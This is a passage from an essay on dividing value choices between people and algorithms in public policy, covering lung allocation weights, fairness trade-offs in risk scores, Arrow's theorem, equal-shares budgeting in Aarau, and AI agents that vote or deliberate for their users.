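In the first year of continuous distribution, the lung transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 for every 100 years that patients spent on the waiting list, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. The rate at which patients died or became too ill for surgery fell by 29%, from 24 to 17. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that access also improved for women and short patients, but is still worse for patients with type O blood and those with many antibodies.

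These figures compare one year with the year before, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the new formula. An HRSA official made the same point to the lung committee in 2025. The fall in deaths is large, though, and the simulations had predicted a fall.

OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* explains that the simulations behind the policy had not screened out donors whose blood type was incompatible with the patient's. OPTN found the error in July 2023, four months after the policy began. Because the simulations let type O patients receive lungs that would have harmed real patients, they seemed to need less help than they did. Their transplant rate fell after the real system began, and OPTN corrected the formula on 27 September 2023.

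The weight for blood type stayed at 5%, which suggests that the correction changed the rating scale. Type O patients now got all 5 available points, type B patients 2.2 and type A patients 0.3. OPTN (2025) found that two years later, deaths on the waiting list had fallen for types B and O, but transplant rates had risen least for type O. The committee planned to adjust the scale again.

This error matters for the division of labour because more moral care would not have revealed it. The committee had based its value judgement about type O patients on a false prediction. OPTN found the mistake because it was tracking results by blood type from the beginning, and the correction came just over six months after the policy started.

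### The emergency change of 2026

The weights determine who is offered an organ only if procurement organisations follow the ranked list. In October 2025 HRSA reported that these organisations were increasingly skipping patients, and that the increase coincided with the new lung formula. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. Under the new formula, the first 25 patients on a list were spread across a median of 16 hospitals, each with its own surgeons to contact. One committee member calculated that going through the top 20 patients could take at least 11 hours. To save time, a procurement organisation may prefer to offer the lungs to a hospital it expects to accept them.

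HRSA wanted a formula that kept lungs closer to where they were donated, but the lung committee disagreed. At its meeting on 17 November 2025 (OPTN, 2025), members noted that skipping had already declined over the previous two months. They also worried about simulations in which children and short patients did slightly worse. Twelve members voted to leave the formula unchanged while they watched the trend. When asked which option they would take if the board insisted on a change, nine chose to raise the distance weight to 15% with a steeper scale, and three abstained.

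Three days later the board adopted that fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). It took effect on 7 May 2026. To make room, OPTN cut every other weight by about a twentieth. Urgency and survival, for example, each fell from 25% to 23.6%.

A change from 10% to 15% sounds modest, but the new scale for distance matters much more than the new weight. Consider two patients who differ only in urgency and distance. One is 100 nautical miles from the donor and can expect to live for half of the coming year. The other is 1,000 nautical miles away and can expect only a quarter of it. OPTN's published formulas give these points for urgency and distance together:

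| Formula | Nearer patient | Sicker patient |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 13.0 | **17.8** |
| New weights with the old distance scale | 17.2 | **20.8** |
| New weights with the new distance scale (May 2026) | **17.1** | 13.8 |

The sicker patient stays ahead if only the weights change, but loses that lead if the scale changes too. Those 900 extra miles used to reduce a patient's score by about 1.7 points and now reduce it by about 9.5, twice what a patient gets for having type O blood. The board had seen simulations of both changes, but the resolution it passed mentions only the percentage. So a points formula can hide rationing after all, when people debate the weights and overlook the scales.

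A serious argument for the board's decision is that if one lung in seven bypasses the list, the committee's weights have no effect on who receives those lungs, and a slightly worse list that people follow may be fairer than a better one they ignore. The simulated rise in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, at first opposed the change and then partly came round to it, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Sinha suggests that a greater weight on distance might weaken the incentive to keep patients on the list until they are desperately ill, and that expert committees can talk themselves into poor decisions.

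Still, nobody had shown that the change would reduce skipping. A representative of the registry that runs the simulations told the committee that the change might even increase skipping, because short and type O patients would have less access to lungs and their hospitals would try to compensate. A study from the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, reported by RT Magazine, estimated that the new weight would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington wrote that OPTN had introduced the 2023 formula largely to reduce the role of geography, and that the board was now reversing this. OPTN (2026) took public comments only from 20 May to 3 July, when the new formula was already in use.

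The board was entitled to overrule its committee, and the measure lapses after a year unless the board adopts it permanently. But the board acted under a federal agency's directive, before patients could comment, and against the advice of the people who had studied the trade-off. The optimiser had made the choice clearer but hadn't settled who should make it. Because skipping was already falling, a few months of monitoring would have done little harm, and the committee's request for them looks like the better judgement on the evidence the board had.

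### Kidneys

The plan was to move every organ to a points formula, and lungs changed first. OPTN paused its work on the kidney formula in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025). When the board discussed the lung change that November, some members were already considering what it would mean for restarting work on other organs. By April 2026, a working group was instead developing a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys, including criteria for which kidneys qualify (OPTN, 2026).

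## Can people choose the goals and leave the means to machines?

In Boston and in lung allocation, people chose the goals and weights and a program worked out the consequences. Social theorists developed theories of this division of labour long before computers could do such work, with human experts such as economists and civil servants in mind. The objections to those theories apply to machines too.

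### Ends and means

In *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, an English edition of essays from the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber (1949) gives the classic account of what science can do for someone with a goal. Science can identify the means that would achieve the goal, and so show whether it is realistic. It can predict the side effects, including what the person would have to sacrifice of other things they value. It can also bring out the ideals behind the goal and check them for contradictions. But the person who acts has to make the choice, because "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do".

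Weber's reason is that people's deepest values conflict and no evidence can rank them. *Science as a Vocation* compares them to warring gods. An engineer usually gets the goal from somebody else, but nobody gives a society its ultimate goals. When the only way to reach a goal is one that a person finds unacceptable, a teacher can point out that the person must give up either the goal or the objection, but must not make the choice for them.

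Weber did not think the line was easy to keep to. He admitted that scholars' values had often slipped into their arguments unannounced, even into their findings about causes. He also warned that a compromise between two parties is no more scientific than either extreme. If he is right, averaging the weights that doctors and patients gave to urgency may be a fair way to settle their disagreement over lungs, but the average is no more objective than either group's figure.

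### Three ways to combine expertise and politics

*Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) summarises three relations between science and politics that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas described in 1963. In the decisionistic model, politicians who know little science decide, and a professional administration carries out their wishes. In the technocratic model, a well-informed administration dominates the politicians. In the pragmatic model, the two work together and neither is in charge.

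A city that uses an optimiser could follow any of these models. A decisionistic council sets the charge for an early start at $700 and accepts whichever timetable the optimiser produces. In a technocratic city, the planners announce that the bus budget leaves only one workable timetable, and the council approves it. A pragmatic council looks at several timetables, realises that it cares about something it never mentioned, and asks the planners to revise them. The public takes part in the discussion.

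Habermas favoured the pragmatic model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he objected that technocracy reduces questions about how to live to technical problems. If officials treat economic growth as a necessity, for example, nobody gets to ask what kind of growth people want or what they would give up for it.

Sager used a written survey to look for the three models in the alcohol-prevention policies of Swiss cantons. Cantons where administrators dominated had the broadest and most adequate policies on paper, while those where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. Overall, the best arrangement was a dominant administration with close links to scientists. This counts against the idea that officials should simply carry out orders. But the study measured how well cantons designed and delivered their policies, and an administration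 can do both well while pursuing a goal that residents never chose.

### Citizens in the driver's seat

Christiano (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, offers a democratic version of the division between goals and means. Citizens choose society's basic aims by electing representatives who stand for different packages of them. These aims include everything citizens value for its own sake, the limits they place on the state, and the trade-offs among all of these. Legislators bargain over the packages, and experts and administrators work out how to achieve the result. For example, economists would assess whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, and voters would decide how much unemployment to accept for the sake of higher pay.

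Christiano is answering the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that most people have little reason to study policy because one vote almost never decides an election. Christiano accepts that people with jobs and families can't also master economics, but argues that they learn about their own values and interests just by living. They also have more at stake in the choice of aims than in the choice of scientific theories, because aims favour one group over another more strongly. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, adds that people successfully rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they cannot follow.

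Experts might still ignore what voters asked for, or get the science wrong. Christiano describes four checks on them:

- **Solidarity.** Experts who share a background or political aims with the people they serve, as members of a party often do, need less supervision.
- **Overlapping understanding.** An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who knows less economics and more politics. The analyst explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to voters. Detail is lost along the way, but enough survives for people to catch some of the mistakes.
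- **Competition.** Each party's experts have an incentive to expose the errors of the other side.
- **Sanctions.** Experts who get things wrong can lose their reputation or their access to politicians, and voters can throw out the party that listened to them.

Together these checks filter out theories that lack support from a substantial part of the expert community. A politician may use any theory that remains, even without being able to say why it is better than its rivals. Christiano claims only that a democracy can work like this, and concedes that existing parties and interest groups do not represent every part of society. The checks matter a lot because the proposal limits what voters decide without limiting the power of government, as Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) points out.

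The checks would work differently on a machine. A program has no career to lose, so sanctions have to fall on the people who build it, buy it or follow its advice, and solidarity has to be with those people too. Overlapping understanding could become easier, since a language model can explain a timetable in as much detail as a councillor wants. But competition could weaken. If rival parties consult the same company's model, or models trained on much the same text, both may get the same wrong answer and have no reason to suspect it.

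Christiano also gives citizens a part in the experts' work, beyond choosing the aims. They can suggest problems to study and point out where a theory doesn't fit their experience, which helps prevent research from reflecting the interests of a single class.

### Goals that change along the way

The American philosopher John Dewey thought it was a mistake to set goals before considering the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners find the meat delicious, and people start burning down houses whenever they want more. The tale is funny because nobody wants roast pork enough to burn down a house for it. People find out how much they want something, and whether they want it at all, partly by learning what it takes to get it.

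Henry Richardson builds on this in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), a book about how democracies reason about the goals of policy. Legislatures often give agencies vague or conflicting goals, so the agencies have to work out what the goals are as well as the best means of achieving them. Richardson also objects to using cost-benefit analysis as the standard for good decisions, because it takes people's valuations as given, whereas intelligent people would revise them as they learn more.

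Weber could accept part of this. If a council learns that sparing a pupil an early start costs $667 and decides that this is too much, it has used science to find the price but made the choice itself. Richardson goes further by arguing that people may also discover what their goal means. In Boston, officials learned that "equity" could mean two different things only after protests over an actual timetable, and they could not have learned this from a list of prices.

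If people form their goals by looking at timetables, whoever picks which five to show them, out of thousands, has some power over what they end up wanting.

### How much evidence is enough?

Another objection is that the factual half of the work also involves value judgements. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

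Consider a child-protection office that receives reports from teachers and neighbours. A program estimates the probability, *p*, that the child in each report is in danger, and the office decides whether to send an investigator. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss, meaning a child left in danger. If it investigates, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, meaning a safe family put through a frightening visit. Investigating is better when the first of these costs is larger, which is when:

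*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a child in danger and making an unnecessary visit are equally bad, the threshold for a visit is 0.5. If the miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. A family with a probability of 0.3 gets a visit at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5, on the same evidence. Many software packages default to 0.5, and an office that keeps the default treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

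The formula assumes that a visit always protects a child who is in danger. If visits work only half the time, they are worth less, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. So the right threshold depends both on a judgement about harm and on a factual question, which is how often investigators' visits protect children in danger.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report their probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted a claim about the probability, and somebody had to judge that the evidence for that claim was good enough.

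Jeffrey's advice is still useful for machines. A program that reports a probability of 0.3 lets the office choose the threshold for investigating, while one that only prints "investigate" already has a threshold built in. But even when a program reports probabilities, its builders had to make value judgements about which past cases counted as "danger" and how much testing was enough.

### Fair to whom?

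Suppose the office serves two districts, Northside and Southside, and gets 100 reports from each. Each report is about a different child. The program gives each family a score of either 80% or 20%. The office considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, so it investigates only the families that score 80%.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Families scoring 80% | 50 (40 in danger, 10 safe) | 20 (16 in danger, 4 safe) |
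| Families scoring 20% | 50 (10 in danger, 40 safe) | 80 (16 in danger, 64 safe) |
| Safe families investigated | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Children in danger missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The scores are calibrated in each district, which means, for example, that 80% of the families who score 80% there have a child in danger. Yet a safe family in Northside is more than three times as likely to get a visit as one in Southside, and a child in danger is two and a half times as likely to be missed in Southside as in Northside.

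Better programming would not remove the conflict unless the predictions became perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why with a formula that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false-alarm rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of reported children who are in danger; *v* is the share of investigated families in which the child is in danger; and *m* is the share of children in danger whom the office misses. If the two districts have the same *v* and *m* but different *b*, their false-alarm rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a program that never raises a false alarm. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores with any number of levels.

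The office could equalise the error rates by treating the districts differently, but some people would be worse off. To cut the share of children missed in Southside to 20%, it would have to visit 48 of the 80 low-scoring families there, chosen at random. That would raise the share of safe Southside families investigated from 6% to 62%. It could instead equalise both error rates by ignoring about a third of the high-scoring families in Northside and visiting 8% of the low-scoring ones in Southside, but it would then miss about 38 children rather than 26.

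This conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

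A good argument for calibration with a single threshold is that families with the same risk get the same treatment. That argument is weaker if the records are distorted. If teachers and neighbours watch poor families more closely, for instance, the office will find a larger share of the danger in those families, and a score can match the records perfectly while overstating the difference between the districts. Research can help measure this distortion, but it can't settle whether sparing safe families or finding children in danger should count for more. A technical team that picks a fairness measure on its own is therefore making a moral choice for the city.

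### Value choices in technical language

Pournaras and colleagues object that any single score oversimplifies a society, and that data-driven methods give too much weight to what is easy to measure and too little to things like trust, friendship and freedom. Keeping several goals separate and showing people the Pareto frontier addresses the first objection but not the second, because the frontier leaves out any harm that nobody has measured. The child-protection office can count missed children and unnecessary visits, but it will have more trouble counting the parents who stop asking a teacher for help because they are afraid of being reported.

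Technical terms can also make a value choice look like a mathematical result. San Francisco's old school-assignment system used an algorithm that matched pupils to schools according to their families' ranked choices. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* cites the scholar Hitzig's criticism that such algorithms assume the ideal outcome is for every pupil to get their first choice. Economists often present this view of how to distribute school places as objectively optimal, but a district may also want mixed schools, as San Francisco did.

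Human experts overreach in a similar way. Christensen, Holst and Molander point out in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (2022) that medical experts in the pandemic knew how a virus spreads but had no special knowledge of how to weigh deaths against civil liberties and economic costs. In mass demonstrations, epidemiologists saw a danger of infection, lawyers a fundamental right, and some political scientists democratic participation. A government that consulted only one of these professions would have received a value judgement along with the facts. Politicians' wishes can also influence the facts that experts present. Critics accused the scientists who advised Boris Johnson to delay Britain's first lockdown of paying too much attention to polls and what politicians wanted.

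### Returning the choices to people

These objections defeat the simplest version of the division, in which people write down their goals once and a machine does the rest. A defender can instead let people revise their goals after seeing the machine's options and then have it search again, as in the interactive optimisation that San Francisco used for its start times. Much of the division survives, because the machine still searches and people still decide what it searches for. This version also accommodates Dewey's point, since people learn from the options.

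But repetition alone would not have exposed the 0.5 threshold or the choice of fairness measure, because neither appears in a list of options. Somebody has to look for the value choices inside the model. One way is to change a setting, run the program again and see who gains and who loses. If the recommendations hardly change, technicians can keep choosing the setting. If they change a lot and more data could show which setting is correct, the office needs research. If they change a lot but no data could show this, the people who set the goals should choose. By this test, the new distance scale for lungs belonged in the organ board's 2025 resolution, next to the new weight.

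This takes time, and governments are already slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to handle 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation of the new rule. Caputo argues that governments need experts to handle complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to check. AI could make these decisions easier to check by searching the records and identifying the assumptions and trade-offs behind them, so that outsiders can test them.

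Caputo also proposes a legal rule for when an update to an AI system changes the policy the system applies and therefore needs a new public procedure. Without such a rule, a supplier's update could lower the child-protection threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, and many more families would get visits even though nobody had voted for the change.

However, selecting the important assumptions involves a judgement about what matters, and a machine that does this may leave out the one residents would have cared about most. Overseers would therefore need to be able to query the model directly, change its settings and ask for options that nobody has shown them.

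## Can a machine work out people's values and combine them?

Asking people to look at options, revise their goals and look again takes a lot of their time. A more ambitious proposal is to have a machine learn what each person values and combine those values into a goal for the whole group. The machine would have to learn each person's values correctly and combine them fairly, and combining them is difficult even if the machine has learned them perfectly.

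### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose a machine knows exactly how three residents rank three uses for an empty plot of land: a playground (A), a garden (B) and a car park (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | A | B | C |
| Resident 2 | B | C | A |
| Resident 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever the town builds, a majority would rather have something else. The order of voting then decides the result. If the town votes on A against B and puts the winner up against C, it gets C. If it starts with B against C, it gets A. More data about the residents wouldn't help, because the machine already has every ranking.

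In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem covers any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. It sets five conditions, each of which sounds reasonable:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
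- If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- Whether the group puts A above B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

No rule can meet all five. Majority voting fails on consistency, as the example of the three residents shows. A common alternative gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins by 7 points to 6. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Some people will accept this, because the points reflect that two voters put A last. Others will object that an option nobody ranked first should not decide the winner. Choosing which conditions to give up is a value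 choice.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so a machine might avoid it by measuring how much each person stands to gain, but somebody would then have to choose a formula for combining the gains. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between health proposals. In one example, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of two others, while the second cuts it by $51 for all three. Adding the gains favours the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153, while multiplying them favours the equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201. Where the two formulas disagreed, people strongly preferred the proposal favoured by multiplying. The formulas disagreed in only about 17% of randomly generated scenarios, but a public body would still need to pick one for such cases. It couldn't leave the choice to a survey alone, because it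 would also need a rule for combining the survey's answers.

Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, describe a program that learns a group's preferences from votes. Before it starts, a facilitator has to choose explicitly where to set it on a range from favouring the group's average to favouring its worst-off member.

### Equal shares in Aarau

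In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects for part of a city's budget and vote on them. Cities usually fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose ten residents have a budget of 100 to spend:

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Funded by vote count? | Funded by equal shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football pitch | 50 | 6 | yes | yes |
| Running track | 50 | the same 6 | yes | no |
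| Reading room | 40 | the other 4 | no | yes |

If projects are chosen by vote count, the six residents in the majority get everything and the other four get nothing. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose giving every voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports. Here each resident gets 10. The six supporters of the football pitch pay about 8.33 each and have 10 left between them, which is too little for the running track. The other four spend their combined 40 on the reading room.

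That leaves 10 unspent. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* recommends running the calculation with a larger budget than the real one, which uses up more of the money. The city has to make sure the winning projects still fit the real budget.

The drawback of equal shares is lower total satisfaction. If we count one point whenever a resident gets a project they support, vote count scores 12 and equal shares scores 10. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, found the same pattern in 35 real budgets: equal shares did better on every measure of fairness, but total satisfaction was slightly lower. The city should decide whether the gain in fairness justifies the loss in satisfaction.

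In 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau, which has about 22,000 residents, used equal shares to decide how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), who helped to design the vote, report in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* that 17 projects won, whereas seven would have won by vote count. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) adds that every district received some of the money, which would not have happened under vote count.

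The most prominent losing project was a "wild bees' paradise", the third most popular. About a third of voters supported it, but it would have cost 40% of the budget. Voters start with equal shares of the money, so its supporters could not have paid for it even by pooling their entire shares.

Even so, supporters of the bee project on the whole preferred equal shares to vote count and found it fairer. This is impressive evidence of perceived legitimacy, because people who lose usually have the least reason to like the rule. Among all those surveyed, the proportion who preferred equal shares rose from 54% before the vote to 80% after it, and the proportion who found it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. But only 53% understood how the method picks winners, and 41% thought it fair that popular projects are harder to fund. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025)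 reports that 3,593 people took the survey before the vote and 808 took the one after it, and those who stayed may have been keener than the rest.

The city's own final report, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), is also less positive. It records that about 1,700 people voted, against a target of 5,000, and that the method was hard to explain. Asked whether the city should use the method again, respondents gave an average of 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10. By the end of 2024, residents had completed nine of the 17 projects and abandoned three.

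Equal shares has since spread to Winterthur, another Swiss city, where 38 residents used a version of it in 2025 to divide 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposals (Yang and Scheurer, *Komitee Equal Shares*, 2025).

In Aarau, a program did only the arithmetic. Residents proposed the projects and assigned the points, and the city chose the rule. A machine that learned people's values would also fill in their ballots.

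### Learning from paired choices

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system of this kind for driverless cars. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that describes unavoidable accidents and asks visitors which of two outcomes they prefer. About 1.3 million people made more than 18 million choices. The system works in four steps:

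1. **Collect choices.** Each outcome is a list of features, such as the number of victims and their ages.
2. **Fit weights to each person.** The program finds the weights that best explain that person's choices.
3. **Average the weights** across everybody.
4. **Apply them.** When a car faces a dilemma, the system picks the outcome with the highest average score. It does this only if the car has no technical way of avoiding the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

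The second step assumes that people choose with some randomness:

probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ(score of *x* − score of *y*)

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. Suppose someone's choices fit a weight of 0.5 for each life saved and an extra 0.3 if the life is a child's. Saving three adults scores 1.5 and saving two children scores 1.6. The difference is 0.1, so the model predicts that this person will save the children 54% of the time.

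Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in this model the outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties for first place, under all the common voting rules. This gets round Arrow's theorem only because the system has already made a value choice by averaging everybody into a single voter, whose preferences can't go round in a circle.

Kidney exchange is closer to practical use. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a match. Two such patients can swap donors if each matches the other's, and longer rings are possible. Several countries already use computers to find the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. When two sets give the same number, something has to break the tie.

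Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to break ties with learned preferences. They had 289 online workers choose between fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before the diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers then gave each type of patient a score, *p*, that fitted the choices:

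probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose the healthy patient over the other 81% of the time (1 / 1.236). The 70-year-old heavy drinker in remission scored 0.003.

The program finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number. In simulations, the overall share of patients matched with a donor stayed at about 62%, but the program matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

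Noothigattu and colleagues object that these scores do not measure how much a transplant is worth. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's transplant is worth nine times as much. This hardly matters for breaking ties, since the results barely changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order. It would matter a great deal if the program could give up two transplants for low-scoring patients to secure one for a high-scoring patient. Freedman and colleagues ruled that out because they had never asked people about such cases. The researchers therefore set the rule that more transplants always come first, which is probably the most important value judgement in the system.

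The survey also can't show whether a health service may give patients lower priority because they drink. Of the 100 people who suggested criteria at the start, 53 said health behaviour, such as diet or drug use, should count, and five said it should not. A patient who misses out on a kidney because of such a rule could still call it unjust, however many people agreed with it. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and medical staff. The American lung committee was similarly cautious and treated the weights from its own paired comparisons as advice.

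### Unstable answers and outvoted minorities

Both systems treat a choice made once as a settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies, of 30 and 82 people, by asking participants the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, people departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time in easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed. In controversial cases, they did so about 10–18% of the time across the two studies. The highest possible figure is 50%, because a person's usual answer is the one they give more often.

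These were probably not accidental selections. In the larger study, people could go back and correct a choice but did so less than 2% of the time. They were also less consistent in cases they found harder.

Random changes in people's answers may cancel out in an average across a million people, though Boerstler and colleagues did not test the average. That doesn't help a machine that is meant to represent one particular person. If people change their answers because they have no settled view, the fitted weights describe a view they never held. Talking to the person again might be more useful than building a better model.

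People's answers can also depend on who is listening. Adachi and colleagues proved that no formula of the kind they study is guaranteed to find a group's true preference from votes influenced by other people, unless everyone agrees on the best option. Their program therefore collects some votes in private, which is slower and more expensive.

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of the population, even when everyone's answers are stable and honest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of the same length. If the majority, 70% of the population, cares only about how many people a car saves, and the minority only about how young they are, the arrows are at right angles because these concerns are unrelated.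 The average arrow then lies 23 degrees from the majority's and 67 degrees from the minority's. The minority therefore gets its way in 23/90, or 26%, of the cases where the groups disagree, less than its 30% share of the population. Its share of these cases shrinks as the groups become more opposed, falling to 13% when their arrows are 150 degrees apart.

Dishonest answers make this worse. In the right-angle example, the majority can exaggerate by reporting an arrow tilted about 25 degrees away from the minority's. The average then points exactly where the majority wanted, and the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. Sometimes the two sides keep adjusting their answers and never settle, but when they do, the majority wins every dispute.

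A million visitors to a website could hardly coordinate like this, but a hospital association or a drivers' union might if it knew that a survey would set real policy. One remedy is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. This gives a minority its fair share over time and gives nobody a reason to lie, but few patients would want a stranger's opinions to decide who gets a kidney. Another remedy is to keep a separate model for each group and have the models vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests this on Moral Machine data, with one model for each country, and warns that the results do not show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

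### AI representatives

A language model can learn more about people than paired choices reveal, because it can interview them. It could then argue or vote for someone too busy to take part. Pournaras describes a study of more than 50,000 AI stand-ins for absent voters, built with now-outdated models such as GPT-3.5, across 363 scenarios from participatory budgets and national elections. Wrong predictions changed the winners much less under proportional methods such as equal shares than under vote count. That is useful for a city worried about errors, but a stand-in can still misrepresent its voter even when the winners stay the same.

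*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it checks open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows the user well enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements the group might adopt. It can add a statement if it thinks an important position is missing. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that can pick a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

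Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a discussion were to one another, reasoning that agents who reflect different people should sound different. They did not measure how often an agent's opinion matched what its user would have said. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic, although there were only 33 opinions in the second group. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the opinions partly reflected the language model rather than the users. Interviewing people on each topic seems to help, but it takes up the time that the agent was meant to save.

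Better models may well fix this, so suppose an agent could predict its user's vote perfectly. Some earlier research, which Low and colleagues cite, counts an agent as a faithful representative if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person present. That test can't be enough, because in an election that isn't close, almost any ballot would pass it, including one for the candidate the voter detests.

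Predicting each ballot correctly is a stricter test, but a vote is also something a person does. A bank may know that a customer would accept a loan, but the customer owes nothing until they sign. People can also let others act for them. A shareholder can send a proxy to a meeting, and the proxy's vote counts as the shareholder's own even if the shareholder would have voted differently. Permission therefore matters more than accuracy, and even a correct prediction is only information about a voter unless they have authorised it to count as their vote.

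Habermolt's users did give permission, but it covered discussions they might never hear about. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When a user makes a correction, the agent's notes usually change, but the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere do not.

That may be acceptable for an online discussion. For a decision that binds other people, an agent should at least show its user each ballot and wait for approval. This would take more of people's time, and some would never answer. A city could count the agent's prediction in those cases so that these residents have some say, but as Pournaras points out, some people stay away from the polls on purpose, and an agent that voted for them without asking would cancel their protest.

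## Can a machine bring people to agreement?

Voting produces a decision, but people may still disagree afterwards. A group can also talk until its members find something they can all accept. Language models have now done parts of the mediator's job in experiments with thousands of participants, even though a good mediator seems to need tact and the trust of both sides. How well the models did depends on what agreement means. Members of a group may all be willing to sign the same statement, they may change their minds, or they may accept a decision they still think is wrong, as a school board needs parents to do when their preferred timetable loses.

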